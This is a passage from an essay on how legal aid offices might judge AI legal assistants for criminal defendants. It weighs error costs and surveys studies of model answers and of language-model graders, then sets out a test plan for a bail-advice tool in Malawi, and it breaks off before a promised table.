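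The harm done by a wrong answer varies enormously between questions. If a wrong answer does no more harm than a right one does good, a tool that is wrong 10% of the time is far better than nothing, even if nobody checks it. If the harm is 365 times as great as the good, as it might be with a plea, an unchecked tool would have to be wrong less than once in 366 answers to be better than nothing. An office could therefore reasonably let the public ask an assistant what to bring to a bail hearing but not whether to plead guilty.

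### Better than what?

Many users of an assistant would otherwise have had some other help, although people often compare the assistant with no advice. The next table compares four alternatives, again with invented numbers. A question that gets no answer counts as zero. The last column assumes the assistant is still wrong 10% of the time and gives the share of those errors that users would have to catch for it to do better than each alternative.

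| Alternative | Right | Wrong | Wrong answers caught | Net value | Catch rate the assistant needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No advice | 0% | 0% | – | 0 | More than 55% |
| Paralegal | 70% | 5% | 50% | +0.2 | More than 65% |
| Overloaded lawyer | 60% | 2% | 50% | +0.4 | More than 75% |
| General chatbot | 80% | 20% | 6% | −2.96 | Any |

The lawyer in this example answers fewer questions than the paralegal because she has less time for each client, but she is wrong less often. If an assistant replaced her, its users would need to catch three quarters of its errors, and few defendants could. Public defenders also know things that no law library contains, such as how a particular judge tends to rule and what the prosecution is willing to offer, according to Amy McFarland, another Illinois judge quoted by WGLT. If the assistant answers only the questions that the lawyer never gets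 to, its answers should be compared with no advice.

In the chatbot row, a specialised assistant that is worse than nothing for a defendant alone (−0.98) is still a large improvement if he would otherwise have asked a general chatbot (−2.96). Some defendants already use general chatbots. McFarland has seen more self-represented people using AI for documents and arguments, and has warned defendants that "ChatGPT didn't go to law school". LawSites' *Legal Aid Organizations Embrace AI at Twice the Rate of Other Lawyers* (2025) reports that 74% of the legal aid organisations surveyed were also using AI, although Everlaw, which sells legal software, conducted the survey.

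A new assistant will also attract people who would have asked nobody. With these numbers, it does good overall only if more than a third of its users would otherwise have used the general chatbot. Developers could estimate that share by asking users at the start what they would have done without it.

The assistant may even draw people away from lawyers. Zhang and colleagues studied American federal civil cases. Excluding prisoners' cases, the share with a self-represented party had stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% for nearly two decades, but it reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. Compared with prisoners' petitions in the same districts, it rose by 6.6 percentage points. The figures don't show how many of these people would have hired a lawyer and how many would never have gone to court. A criminal defendant who gives up a public defender because a chatbot sounds competent makes a much worse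 choice than someone who uses one because no lawyer is available. In McLean County, which bans phones in the courtroom, he also couldn't use the chatbot during hearings.

### Where the rule can mislead

The assistant may be wrong more often on the most dangerous questions, which its overall error rate would not show. Suppose nine questions in ten have a potential harm of 1 and the tenth has a potential harm of 191, so that the average is still 20. If the assistant gets 8% of the ordinary questions and 28% of the dangerous ones wrong, its overall error rate is still 10%, but the expected harm before anyone checks is 5.4 per question instead of 2. Even a user who caught 80% of the errors would be slightly worse off than with no advice.

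*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people without lawyers ask questions in ways that are especially likely to produce errors, and are the least able to detect those errors. They may also trust a wrong answer more when it agrees with a mistaken belief they already had about the law. If their questions do produce more errors, a test in which lawyers write the questions would underestimate *e* for them.

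The rule is too strict in one respect, because it treats going without advice as neutral when a person without advice still has to do something. If the bicycle suspect would have explained himself to the police anyway, an assistant that wrongly tells him to do so hasn't made him worse off. An incomplete list of what to bring to a bail hearing is better than no list, provided it doesn't stop him from asking someone else. Testers should ask what each kind of user would have done without the tool, and count only the harm the advice added.

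The benefit also depends on the user's circumstances. A correct explanation of bail does little to help a man in a cell if he can't phone the relative who would guarantee his return to court.

### Timely advice from people

Justice Defenders reports that it supported 8,201 people in the first quarter of 2026 and that 4,006 were released. These figures come from its own newsletter, which asks for donations and describes cases it selected. There is no comparison group, and some would have been released without help. The individual cases are more useful because they show what the paralegals did.

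Some of the paralegals' work was providing legal information, which a language-model assistant could also do if it had the right documents. Ugandan police had arrested Ssemambo Joshua for murder, and he would qualify for mandatory bail after a fixed time on remand. A paralegal tracked the date and prepared the application in advance, and the High Court granted bail in November 2025. In another case, a paralegal noticed that a prisoner's record listed his prison terms as consecutive, which the trial court had never ordered. The High Court corrected the error, which reduced his total time in custody.

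Other cases needed a person. For Enock, the paralegal found people to guarantee his return, contacted his family, and drafted and filed the application. In Machakos, James Makau Sila was accused of stealing. A chatbot could have told him that reconciliation was possible, but it took a paralegal to mediate between him and the complainant, who then withdrew the case. Sila left prison the same day.

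The plea cases are harder to judge. At 17, Samuel Njaramba Kamande faced a charge of robbery with violence, which Kenyan law treats as one of the gravest crimes. A paralegal guided him through plea bargaining, and he got a reduced charge and a four-month sentence he had already served. That is an excellent result if the evidence against him was strong, but he may have given up an acquittal if it was weak, and the newsletter doesn't describe the evidence. An assistant that urged quick pleas could produce many similar success stories while harming innocent people.

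### Law professors rate the models' answers

*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with human experts. Sixteen American professors of contract law wrote questions of the kind that students bring to office hours, and the researchers chose 40. Each professor answered ten that someone else had written. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 40, as did NotebookLM, a Google tool that could search the course textbook. The professors then made 2,918 comparisons between pairs of answers, without knowing who had written them, and each time chose the one they would rather give a student.

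The models won 75% of their comparisons with professors. The professors flagged 3.5% of the models' answers and 12.1% of their colleagues' answers as harmful to a student's learning. The rate for individual professors ranged from 1% to almost 40%.

The professors were supposed to write for no more than three minutes and do no research, so their answers are good evidence that hurried experts do worse than people tend to assume. A public defender answering a question in a courthouse corridor works under similar conditions, which makes the comparison fairer than it may seem. But a lawyer with an afternoon to research an appeal would probably do much better than these professors.

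The study is much weaker evidence about advice for criminal defendants. First-year contract law is taught from textbooks all over the United States, and the models evidently knew it well. Gemini did slightly better without the textbook than NotebookLM did with it, even on questions that the book could answer. Models know other law less well. Manrique and colleagues cite an earlier test on questions from Bolivia, Colombia and Puerto Rico in which models did worst in criminal and administrative law. In the study, "harmful" also meant bad for learning, and a student who learns a rule wrongly can correct the mistake before the exam. Longer answers tended to win, although Salinas and colleagues found that length and other features of style explained only part of the models' advantage.

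### Trials with people who do legal work

Randomised trials mostly find that AI makes legal workers faster, and newer trials find that it also improves their work. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, law students using GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently. The least skilled students gained the most. University of Minnesota Law School's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* describes a later trial with about 100 students, in which those who used AI to synthesise legal materials did 50% to 70% better. When all the students then used AI to revise a memo, weak drafts often improved, but some strong ones got worse.

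These results suggest that paralegals could gain more than experienced lawyers, but neither trial included paralegals. Paralegals are also less able than law students to notice when a revision has made an argument worse.

The trial by Worledge and colleagues is the most encouraging because it measured whether people caught the AI's errors. They gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and asked them to check debt cases against seven legal requirements. Half had an assistant that recommended an answer and highlighted the supporting lines in the case file. Average accuracy rose from about 88% to 94%, and the time per requirement fell by about a quarter. The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, though they sometimes accepted an error that students working alone avoided.

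A catch rate above 50% is much better than the 6% estimated for a defendant alone, probably because each question had a yes-or-no answer and the student could check the evidence in a file of about 55 pages. Comparing a charge sheet with a police statement would be a similar task, but deciding whether a bail application has left out a helpful ruling would be different, because nothing in the file reveals the omission.

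Studies in working offices give weaker evidence. Chien and Kim (2025), in *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, gave 91 people paid AI tools for one or two months, and 90% reported higher productivity. But as LSC's *Results from the First Field Study of AI for Legal Aid* explains, everyone got the tools, and only extra support, such as office hours, was assigned at random. The study can show that support helps people use AI, but not how much AI helps. Outside law, Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a trial in which a chatbot raised the accuracy of public benefits caseworkers by 40% on average. Use tended to decline over time without continued support, so a gain that a legal aid office measures in the first week may not last.

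Offices can also catch a larger share of errors by assigning someone to check the answers. Citizens Advice, a British charity, tested an AI assistant called Caddy in six local offices. According to Stanford Law School, a supervisor had to review every answer, and clients always spoke to a human. This protects clients well but takes time that an overloaded office may not have.

None of these trials measured whether a client got a better result. The closest evidence on outcomes for people acting alone is discouraging. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, looked for signs of AI writing in civil complaints that self-represented people had filed in American federal courts. Courts dismissed 61.1% of the complaints with strong signs of AI and 53.6% of the others, and the AI group won no more often. People with weaker cases may be more likely to use AI, so this doesn't show that AI made the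 complaints worse. Cohen-Sasson also had to infer AI use from the text, which is open to dispute. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticises another study for relying on AI-detection software.

### The planned study in Kenya

The Kenyan pilot with community paralegals and chiefs could start to fill this gap, because it is meant to track what happens to the disputes. The outcomes J-PAL lists include those already described, the cost of obtaining justice, and whether people consider the process fair. The researchers, Felix Hasselblad and Matteo Pianella, have to make the assistant reflect customary practice as well as Kenyan statutes. That is sensible, because chiefs and elders handle 67% of disputes in Kenya, according to *Kenya's Community-Based Paralegals*.

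The pilot has no published results yet, and it covers land and property. A wrong answer about a boundary can ruin a family, but a mediator and the neighbour both have time to object before anything happens. A suspect in a police interview has no such protection. Even if the tool proved very helpful in Kenya, we would therefore learn little about whether paralegals should use it for pleas. IPA's *Testing an AI-Powered Consumer Protection Tool to Improve Redress* describes a similar pilot in Uganda, which concerns complaints about digital finance.

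### Would cheap tools become an excuse?

An assistant could help everyone who uses it today and still make future defendants worse off. The argument is that governments, which owe poor defendants a lawyer but dislike paying for one, could use a cheap assistant as a reason not to provide one. A finance ministry could cite it when refusing to hire more lawyers, or a court could decide that the "interests of justice" no longer require a lawyer in a minor case. Software would then replace lawyers only for people who can't afford their own. *Why Public Defense Should Incorporate AI Carefully* (Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) quotes a defender from the Princeton interviews who said that "clients have a right to counsel, not to machines".

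Poor defendants could also be the ones left without AI. Clark (2026), in *Parity in Practice*, a white paper for American criminal defence lawyers, cites the law professor Drew Simshaw's warning about two-tiered systems. If the best AI is better than ordinary legal help, wealthy clients and large firms will buy it, and poor defendants will have overworked lawyers who lack it. Clark concludes that defenders have an ethical duty to use AI, partly because prosecutors already do. That seems too strong, given that some good drafts got worse in the Minnesota trial. A duty to learn enough about AI to decide when to use it would be easier to defend.

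People who favour early use reply that the shortage of lawyers won't end. In *How California's strict AI rules threaten access to justice*, Joe Stephens (2026) calls the shortage in criminal defence "a permanent, systemic crisis" and says that generative AI at first seemed a revolutionary answer. Stephens runs a public defender office inside a law school and also works for a company that sells services to lawyers. Georgetown Law makes a similar point about civil cases, calling AI the one resource that self-represented people can afford. Malawi's Legal Aid Bureau was already badly underfunded before ChatGPT existed, which supports this reply by showing that governments can underfund defence without AI as an excuse.

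But the reply only justifies helping people whom no lawyer would have reached, not treating the assistant as the lawyer the state owes them. A government could prevent that confusion by stating in its legal aid rules that access to software never counts as representation. Tools for defenders carry less of this risk because a lawyer still does the work. For example, the New Jersey search tool that Stammbach and Henderson helped build finds useful briefs and other documents in the public defender's own files.

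The fear that AI will replace funding is so far a prediction, and at least one state has moved to expand public defense. In August 2025, well after chatbots had become common, Illinois passed a law creating a statewide public defender's office, intended to reduce caseloads and add paralegals, investigators and social workers. Ghana may be a harder test, because its Legal Aid Commission now has Kwame AI's platform for free. The Commission's next few budgets will show whether the government still pays for more lawyers.

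## Testing with the questions that defenders and defendants ask

The rule for comparing an assistant with having no help requires an error rate, and an error rate applies only to questions like those used to measure it. An assistant that answers 10% of bar exam questions wrong may answer 5% or 50% of a defendant's questions wrong. To use the rule, a legal aid office needs a test that resembles its own work and graders who can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

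### What a score measures

A test is valid if it measures what people use its score to judge. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks (standard tests for comparing language models), warns that a high score on a test with low validity "may be irrelevant or even misleading". A test can be valid for one purpose and not for another. Butler and Butler's questions on Victorian criminal law could help a Melbourne barrister choose an AI assistant, but they would be much less useful in choosing one for defendants, because experts wrote them and they require expert knowledge.

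In 2023 researchers reported that GPT-4 could pass the American bar exam, the test for new lawyers. Other researchers dispute this, but Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* that the press coverage suggested to the public that chatbots could answer legal questions. In a typical bar question, a passenger suing a driver calls a witness to testify that the driver ran a red light, but the witness says the opposite. The candidate picks one of four answers on whether the passenger may call a second witness to contradict the first. The examiner has already collected the facts, removed the irrelevant ones and identified the issue, which is much of what a defence lawyer does. The multiple-choice part of the exam also covers general American rules, not those of the state where a client faces trial.

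Tests on contract clauses omit even more. A model might have to decide whether a single clause limits a company's liability, with all the information it needs in the clause itself. A good score suggests that the model could also read a list of bail conditions correctly. But these tests don't measure whether it would find the right ruling, notice that a statute had changed or ask how old the accused is.

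### New Jersey's defenders try a chatbot

The New Jersey Office of the Public Defender tested an AI assistant on the office's own questions before adopting one. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the work, which the office did with Princeton University researchers. Experienced defenders put 100 queries to Google's NotebookLM, which had a small set of relevant briefs (written arguments to a court) to work from, and 66% of its answers still had problems. Some invented citations or pointed to the wrong source, some failed to deal with fine legal distinctions, and others were incomplete, wordy or irrelevant.

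On contract law, law professors usually preferred answers from NotebookLM and one other tool to their colleagues' answers. The results are compatible, because the professors chose the better of two answers while the defenders looked for any problem. But an office that had read only the professors' study would have expected a much better tool. The 66% counts wordy answers as well as those with invented cases, and Stammbach and colleagues give no breakdown, so the share of critical errors could be much lower.

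The office also considered searching all state and federal judgments, but decided against it because the results might include rulings that were no longer good law. It chose to search its own past briefs, which defenders already used as starting points when a case fell outside their specialty. The tool covers 2,896 appeal briefs from the last 25 years, 168 internal documents and 351 public directives. Some of the internal documents and directives contain warnings about overturned cases, which a twenty-year-old brief may rely on.

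The New Jersey Office of the Public Defender (2026), which launched the tool in July, says the tool opens the original document with the relevant section highlighted. A language model also writes a short summary of each result, but the user has to open it, sees a warning first and can't copy the text, so a hurried lawyer can't easily paste an AI-written sentence into a brief. Stammbach and Henderson quote Jennifer Sellitti, who heads the office, as saying that gathering the core arguments used to take hours and "now takes seconds". The published study did not measure the time saved or what happened to clients.

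### How much the search finds

Because the office's briefs are confidential, Stammbach and colleagues built a similar test set from public documents. It has 170 queries that senior defenders actually typed, 96,032 passages from 856 briefs and directives, and 543 passages that the researchers marked as relevant, or about three per query. The main measure is recall in the top five results:

recall at 5 = relevant passages among the first five results / all relevant passages for that query

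The best of eight ready-made embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, reached 37%, so for a query with three relevant passages, roughly one appears in the first five results.

This is less bad than it sounds, because one good brief may be all a defender needs. Defenders who tried the office's own tool marked as relevant about two thirds of the results they assessed. But a passage the search missed may contain the better argument. The 37% could also be too high or too low. The researchers read at most seven passages per query, all of which other models had ranked highly, so nobody knows how many relevant passages they never saw.

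Models that did well on the public set also tended to do well on the office's confidential one (a rank correlation of 0.79). Another defender office could therefore use the public set to shortlist models, though it would need to test them again on its own state's law.

### When training on legal data makes the search worse

A developer who wanted to improve the search might train the embedding model further on existing legal datasets. Stammbach and colleagues tried this with four smaller models. One dataset, BarExam-QA, matches bar exam questions with the law that answers them. Another, LePaRD, matches passages from American judgments with the earlier rulings they quote. The researchers also had a language model invent a query for every passage, first without much control and then more carefully. For the careful version, they trained the query writer on defenders' real queries and discarded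 the poor results. These are the average changes in recall across the four models, calculated from the published results:

| Extra training | Public test set | Office's own briefs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LePaRD | −9.0 points | −10.5 points |
| Invented queries, little control | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| BarExam-QA | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| Invented queries, carefully selected | +2.7 | +1.0 |
| Carefully selected queries, expanded before the search | +6.2 | +4.1 |

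The researchers conclude that training on existing legal benchmarks makes the search worse, which is clearly true of LePaRD. After training on BarExam-QA, three of the four models improved slightly, and the fourth got worse by enough to make the average change negative. This dataset therefore seems nearly useless for this purpose but not harmful in general.

A developer who relies on the wrong test can badly misjudge a model. After training on LePaRD, a model called E5-base-v2 rose from 16% to 29% on LePaRD's own test but fell from 25% to 7% on the defenders' queries.

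Expanding the query helped most. Before the search, a language model writes out the legal issue behind the query, the rule, how the rule applies and a conclusion, and then adds a fuller version of the query. With this method and the selected training data, the fairly small E5-large-v2 rose from 27% to 36%, almost level with the much larger Qwen model. This may not save a poor office money, because the model that expanded the queries has 70 billion weights and has to run for every search. Expansion also lowered recall for some larger models that had no extra training.

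### The "reverse 404(b)" query

Rule 404(b) of New Jersey's rules of evidence stops a party from using someone's other crimes to show that he is the sort of person who would commit this one. A party can still use them for a narrower purpose, such as proving who committed the crime. The prosecution usually offers such evidence. If it accuses a man of stealing a bicycle by freezing the lock with gas, it might offer evidence that he had opened other locks in the same unusual way. In reverse 404(b), the defence offers evidence that someone else had opened locks that way, to suggest that the defendant is not the thief.

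One defender searched for "reverse 404b", and the embedding models returned only passages about the ordinary rule, probably because the rule number dominates the embedding of a two-word query. Most defence briefs that discuss the rule presumably argue that the judge should have kept the client's past out of the trial, which is nearly the opposite of what this lawyer needs. They would also give her the wrong test, because the New Jersey Supreme Court held in *State v. Garfole* (1978) that a defendant who uses evidence of other crimes need not show as close a similarity between the crimes as a prosecutor must.

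A keyword search for "reverse 404(b)" would find the briefs that use the phrase but miss those that call the same argument "third-party guilt." Having a model add related terms to the query might work better, provided that those terms fit what "reverse" means here. A bar exam question would probably not expose the problem, because it would state who was offering the evidence and about whom.

Defenders' queries averaged about nine words, and some consisted only of a rule number, such as "803(c)(27)". Keyword searches had the highest share of unhelpful results, at 38%. Testing the tool only with complete, well-written questions would have missed the type of search that failed most often.

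If the library returns five passages on the ordinary rule, the defender can see that they are about the wrong thing, and she loses a few minutes. A chatbot searching the same briefs may write a confident paragraph that applies the prosecution's stricter test to her client. Of the New Jersey results, only the 66% concerns advice. The 37% and the training results concern search, so the 37% doesn't mean that the tool gives bad advice 63% of the time. Stammbach and Henderson argue that the risks defenders fear mostly come from generative AI and chatbots. That seems right for defenders, who can read a brief and judge it. A defendant would get little from a search tool that returned five appeal briefs, so a tool for defendants has to give answers, and its developers have to test those answers.

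### Two people, one passage

Somebody has to decide what counts as a good result, and people often disagree about this. The usual measure of agreement between two graders is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 when two annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. To check the New Jersey test set, an independent annotator with law school experience marked 100 pairs of queries and passages that the researchers had also marked, and kappa was 0.36. If the annotator and the researchers had each marked half of the passages as useful, for example, they would have agreed on 50 pairs by chance, and a kappa of 0.36 would mean that they agreed on 68.

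In two thirds of the disagreements, the annotator accepted passages that were only slightly relevant and the researchers rejected them. They might have disagreed, for example, over a passage about the ordinary 404(b) rule. A lenient grader could accept all five results for the "reverse 404b" query and report a perfect search. An office should therefore define relevance, with examples, before anyone starts grading.

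### Lawyers and a language-model grader in Bangladesh

Marking written answers is slower than marking passages, so researchers increasingly use language models as graders. Aftahee, Farhad and colleagues compared such a grader with lawyers in *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (2025). They collected 250 questions from a Bangladeshi Facebook group in which verified lawyers answer the public. Of these, 42 were about criminal law, including bail. They asked four language models to answer in Bengali in at most five sentences and to cite the relevant law.

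Three licensed lawyers, one of them a criminal specialist, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored the answers to 50 of the questions for factual accuracy, completeness, conciseness and clarity, each out of 5. The lawyers didn't know which model had written which answer.

| Model | Overall, grader | Overall, lawyers | Completeness, grader | Completeness, lawyers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 3.61 | 4.25 | 2.94 | 4.33 |
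| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.77 | 3.96 | 2.94 | 3.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3.27 | 3.55 | 2.30 | 3.45 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.18 | 3.38 | 2.22 | 3.19 |

The grader gave every model a lower overall score than the lawyers did, but both ranked the same two models highest. The lawyers rated GPT-4.1 Mini above Gemini 2.0 Flash on accuracy, completeness and clarity, and chance is unlikely to explain the overall gap (p = 0.001). The grader's scores for the two models, however, did not differ significantly (p = 0.355). The grader may have favoured Gemini 2.0 Flash, since Google made both. The lawyers' preference is less certain than it looks, because the gap was no longer significant (p = 0.15) when Aftahee and colleagues compared all four models at once, which requires stronger evidence for each pair.

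Whether an answer could hurt him matters more to a defendant than whether it scores 4.0 or 4.3. The lawyers were also meant to class each answer as safe, usable with caution or dangerous, but the paper doesn't report these classifications. It reports that the answers included invented citations, wrong procedures and potentially harmful advice, but gives no examples or counts. Aftahee and colleagues required a kappa of at least 0.60 for agreement between the lawyers and describe the agreement as substantial, but they don't report the kappa.

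Escher and colleagues give examples of harmful advice from an American study in which four attorneys each reviewed ten chatbot conversations. In an injury case, one chatbot suggested threatening to file a complaint with the state's insurance department. The attorney noted that lawyers can't do this and that it may count as extortion. Other chatbots gave immigrants incomplete lists of documents, which could lead the authorities to refuse their applications. None of these conversations began with a criminal charge, though the advice about the insurance complaint could have led to one.

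### When language-model graders match experts

Other studies are more favourable to language-model graders. The table uses Cohen's kappa to compare how well people agreed with each other and how well a grader agreed with people. The sources are *PRBench* (2025), on professional questions; *Beyond Case Law* (2026), on questions about statutes; and the study by Escher and colleagues.

| Source | What the graders decided | Two people | Grader and people |
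| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *PRBench* | Whether an answer contains each item on an expert's checklist | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| *Beyond Case Law* | Whether an answer is correct, given the official answer | 0.88 | 0.74 (calculated from its percentages) |
| Escher and colleagues | Whether an answer gives legal advice | 0.78 | About 0.60 |

In *PRBench*, the best graders agreed with an expert as often as a second expert did. When the grader in *Beyond Case Law* erred, it was usually too strict. It failed about 15% of the answers that people considered correct and passed only about 3% of those they considered wrong. Strictness is the better kind of error in a test of legal advice, because an office would rather reject a decent tool than trust a bad one.

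Both of these graders had narrow tasks with clear answers. "Does the answer mention the 48-hour limit?" is easier to mark than "Is this good advice?" But a grader can still mark badly when it has the right answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes how several language models took an exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. GPT-4o graded their papers and was given the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. It still awarded more points than the official committee did, and overlooked many of the legal and logical weaknesses that the committee had found. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a current one would probably do better.

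A grader can also match experts on average and still be wrong about individual answers. In *BenGER* (2026), a study of German legal reasoning, the grader's average mark was within 0.01 points of the human reviewers' average. But the reviewers typically differed by 24 points on the same answer, so staying within their range was not very demanding. In a stricter test of whether a grader could replace an expert, GPT-5.4-mini passed on answers written by people but failed on those written by language models, which are the only kind a test of an assistant includes. Only one expert supplied the comparison, so this result needs repeating, but it is a good reason not to rely on evidence from student essays.

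Researchers can overstate how well graders agree. *AppellateGen* (2026), a benchmark on appeal judgments, reports a kappa of 0.45 between a grader and four legal experts on 50 cases and calls it "substantial", although that value is usually called "moderate". Readers should look for the number and for what the graders had to decide.

Using several graders may help. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark on German public law, cites a study in which a panel of three models agreed with experts' exam marks more closely than its best member did alone. A panel would be less effective at catching mistakes that its models share. On Colombian law, different models usually chose the same wrong option, so a panel of them might well approve it.

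It would make sense for criminal lawyers to write a checklist for each question, including the exceptions and warnings that a safe answer must contain, and for a grader to apply it. The lawyers would then check a sample of the grader's marks. They should look hardest at the answers that passed, because a dangerous answer among those would otherwise reach a defendant.

### Near-perfect scores without a lawyer

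Some researchers test their systems without lawyers. Sha, Sivanesan and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical-Role-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built an assistant that answers questions about judgments of India's Supreme Court. It first labels each sentence by its function, such as fact, argument, precedent or ruling, then searches the parts most likely to answer the question. They tested it with 25 questions on 30 judgments, ten of them criminal, and a language model marked all the answers.

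On the criminal judgments, the assistant scored between 0.95 and 0.99 out of 1 for faithfulness, depending on which model wrote the answers. Faithfulness is the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved text supports. It doesn't measure whether that text applies to the person's case, so an accurate summary of a 1990 judgment on section 302 could score 1 even if the person asking was charged under India's new code.

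The same results were weaker on contextual relevancy, the share of the retrieved text that bears on the question. It was between 0.38 and 0.44 for the criminal judgments, so more than half of the retrieved text was irrelevant by the grader's standard. Most of the irrelevant text seems not to have affected the models' answers, but the scores can't show whether the search missed a passage that would have changed an answer. Sha and colleagues acknowledge that no legal expert reviewed the answers and that automated scores may miss errors in legal reasoning.

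The questions were also easier than most real ones. Many were about facts of a judgment, such as the parties, the judges or the main issues. As with the Nepali questions, someone asking them would already have found the judgment.

### Questions in defendants' own words

None of these tests consists of questions that defendants asked about their own cases. The Bangladeshi questions come closest, since members of the public wrote them. But Aftahee and colleagues left out posts that were mainly emotional, combined unrelated questions or used a lot of dialect. They also excluded posts about ongoing criminal cases if public discussion might harm the proceedings. A woman whose brother was arrested last night could easily write a post that would be excluded on all four grounds.

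The details people leave out may matter more than their spelling or tone. In a pilot study for *LexPilot*, a Chinese benchmark, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 16 students read about a civil case for two minutes and then write to a legal assistant from memory, as if they were the plaintiff. The law students included 87% of the details that experts considered essential, and the others 68%, in messages of similar length. When given incomplete messages, three advanced models alerted the user to missing essential facts in only 4% to 7% of cases, and simply predicted the verdict in 34% to 41%.

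For the benchmark, the researchers made two versions of each of 432 consultations, one complete and one without the decisive facts. Ten models could ask follow-up questions about the incomplete version, but their predictions still scored 24% lower on average than with the complete one. This design would suit criminal cases well because it isolates the harm done by missing facts. However, students who have just read a case file don't write like people who are frightened for themselves, and language models wrote most of the benchmark's consultations, which experts then corrected.

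*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* includes a small experiment in which the researchers added typing errors or irrelevant sentences about scenery to 100 multiple-choice questions from law exams. Three small, older OpenAI models generally got fewer answers right, and their ranking changed. So the best model for a lawyer's tidy question might not be the best for a defendant's message. However, the irrelevant details that defendants add often sound relevant, so sentences about scenery are a poor substitute for them.

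Escher and colleagues wrote their test questions in the first person, based on 65 court cases about people who had taken advice from someone who wasn't a lawyer. The cases concern immigration, bankruptcy, injuries, foreclosure and family law, but not crime. The attorneys complained mainly that the chatbots didn't ask for the facts they needed. One injury lawyer explained that a lawyer has to ask about possible nerve damage because clients "just focus on broken bones". But legally trained authors wrote these questions too, and had decided in advance which facts to mention.

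A message from a 14-year-old in a Lilongwe police station might read, in translation, "they say i stole a bike but i was bringing it back, my uncle knows the owner, how do i get out, they want me to sign a paper". A lawyer who turned this into a test question would probably ask on what grounds a court can refuse bail to a child accused of theft. That question includes the boy's age, which he didn't think to mention and which determines which court will hear his case. But it leaves out the paper, which may be a confession and is the most urgent part of the message, so an assistant could get full marks without telling the boy not to sign.

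Paralegals could collect such messages at police stations and prisons. They would write down the first question word for word, in the language the person used, and add the facts that came out later. A criminal lawyer would then mark which of those facts change the answer. The paralegals should ask for consent, use only closed cases and remove names, because the collection would contain many admissions.

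The grading would also have to penalise harmful follow-up questions. Escher and colleagues' immigration expert objected to a chatbot that asked about overstayed visas and past arrests when nothing protected the answers. In the boy's case, a good assistant would ask how old he is and what the paper says, but not whether he took the bicycle.

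## How much evidence is enough before anyone relies on the tool

Once a legal aid office has realistic questions and graders it trusts, it should decide what result would be good enough before it sees any scores, because people who have spent a year building a tool can easily persuade themselves that 94% is fine. The example below is an assistant that helps paralegals in Malawi with bail questions. Nobody has released such a tool there, so the test results are invented, but the statistics would apply to any assistant.

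### Permitted use and critical errors

A test result applies only to the use that the test covered, so the office has to write that use down. Malawi's Legal Aid Bureau might settle on this:

- Users: paralegals who have had training with the tool. Defendants don't use it directly.
- Questions: how to apply to a magistrate for bail, what the application needs, what to do after a refusal and how to keep to bail conditions.
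- Charges: theft, burglary and assault, for adults only.
- Languages: English and Chichewa.
- Referred to a lawyer: anything about children, murder, sexual offences, police interviews, pleas or appeals.

Bail is a sensible place to start, since a suspect can usually apply again after a bad application but can rarely take back a confession or a plea. The assistant should start by reading the charge sheet. *Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies* (Bednarz, Byram and colleagues, 2026) reports that use of a traffic-ticket tool at the Los Angeles Superior Court more than tripled once it could read the user's ticket. A family law chatbot that couldn't see the facts of a case was only 60% accurate and too unreliable to deploy.

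The Bureau's lawyers then list the critical errors before anyone runs the test:

1. The answer gives a time limit that would let the police hold the suspect too long before bringing him to court.
2. It tells him he can't apply for bail, or can't try again after a refusal.
3. It leaves out something without which the magistrate would probably refuse, such as proof of address.
4. It encourages him to explain what he did, to the police or in the application.
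5. It approves something that would break his bail conditions.
6. It answers a question that it should have referred to a lawyer.

Without such a list, a developer could argue afterwards that a missing proof of address was merely "incomplete". If the lawyers find a new critical error during the test, they should add it to the list and mark all the answers again.

### Weighting errors by severity

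Other errors matter less, and the Bureau can give them weights. Suppose a minor error, such as a wrong subsection number, counts as 1. A serious one, such as leaving out a helpful ruling, counts as 10, and a critical one as 100. Here are two versions of the assistant, each tested on 600 questions, with no more than one error per answer:

| Version | Minor | Serious | Critical | Answers without an error | Weighted errors |
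| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 54 | 6 | 0 | 90% | 114 |
| B | 12 | 3 | 3 | 97% | 342 |

B looks better on the usual score but is three times worse once the errors are weighted. Even with weights, a developer could offset one critical error by correcting a hundred subsection numbers. *AI for Legal Help 2026 Class Report* (Hagan and Al Haider, 2026) describes a team that solved this by taking the worst failures out of the score and treating them as pass or fail. Its tool answered calls to a housing hotline, and the team decided that a pleasant voice should never compensate for turning away someone who qualified for help.

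The Bureau could likewise set a separate limit on critical errors and use the weights only to choose between versions that meet it. The weights are partly arbitrary, so it should also check whether the ranking changes if a serious error counts as 5 or 20.

### How many questions

If the assistant gets 95 out of 100 answers right in a test, its true accuracy could be about 89% to 98% (a 95% confidence interval). It might therefore be wrong anywhere from about once in 50 answers to once in nine.

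Critical errors are rarer, so they take more questions to measure. If an assistant makes a critical error in a share *p* of its answers, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent questions is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 3% and *n* = 100, this comes to about 5%. An assistant that makes a critical error in nearly 3% of its answers could therefore get through 100 questions without one, though it would need some luck. Setting the formula equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The table shows about how many questions the Bureau needs to be 95% confident that the true rate is below a given limit:

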